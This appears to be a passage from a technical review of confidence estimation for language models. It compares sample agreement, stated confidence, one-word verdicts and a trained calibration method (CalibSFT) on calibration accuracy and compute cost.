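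A separate experiment used a form of agreement as the training target, and it did worst of the five targets tested. Its AUROC on mathematics after fine-tuning was 0.577, compared with 0.797 for the CalibSFT target. The experiment was a poor test of agreement between final answers, because the researchers grouped whole responses by text similarity with a very strict threshold, so two solutions with the same final answer could count as different. They also trained this version only on correct responses.

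### What each method costs

The cost of a confidence score depends mostly on how many full answers it requires. The reasoning models that Müller and colleagues tested wrote an average of 4,194 tokens per response on GPQA. At that length, the approximate costs per question are:

| Method | Full answers | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 10 | 41,900 |
| Two samples, each with a stated confidence | 2 | 8,400 |
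| One answer and a one-word verdict | 1 | 4,200 |
| One answer from a model trained to state its confidence | 1 | 4,200 |

A one-word verdict takes about as much compute as writing ten tokens, according to Huang and colleagues, because the model can reuse its stored computations for the question and answer. A verdict with reasoning takes far more. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens for a second pass that judged the model's reasoning, but it improved ranking much less than a second sample did.

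Measuring agreement also requires comparing the answers. Software can match numbers or option letters with almost no computation, but comparing every pair of 16 written answers takes 120 judgements from a language model. When Yu and colleagues replaced those judgements with a simple measure of word overlap, average ECE changed by less than 0.01 for each model, and AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.06.

The extra samples don't always improve calibration. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested confidence in automated grading with two model sizes on three datasets. Stated confidence had the lowest ECE in all six combinations of model size and dataset. Agreement took five times as much compute, and its ECE was 38 percent higher.

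Training takes computation up front but saves it on each later question. For CalibSFT, sampling 1.85 million responses took about 147 GPU-hours, fine-tuning took 9 and reinforcement learning took 122. In those 278 hours, the same hardware could have produced about 3.5 million responses. A trained model that answers once saves nine responses per question compared with ten-sample agreement, so training would reduce total computation after roughly 390,000 questions of similar length. Sampling 10 responses per training question instead of 50 would cut the sampling time to about 32 GPU-hours and the number of questions needed to about 230,000.
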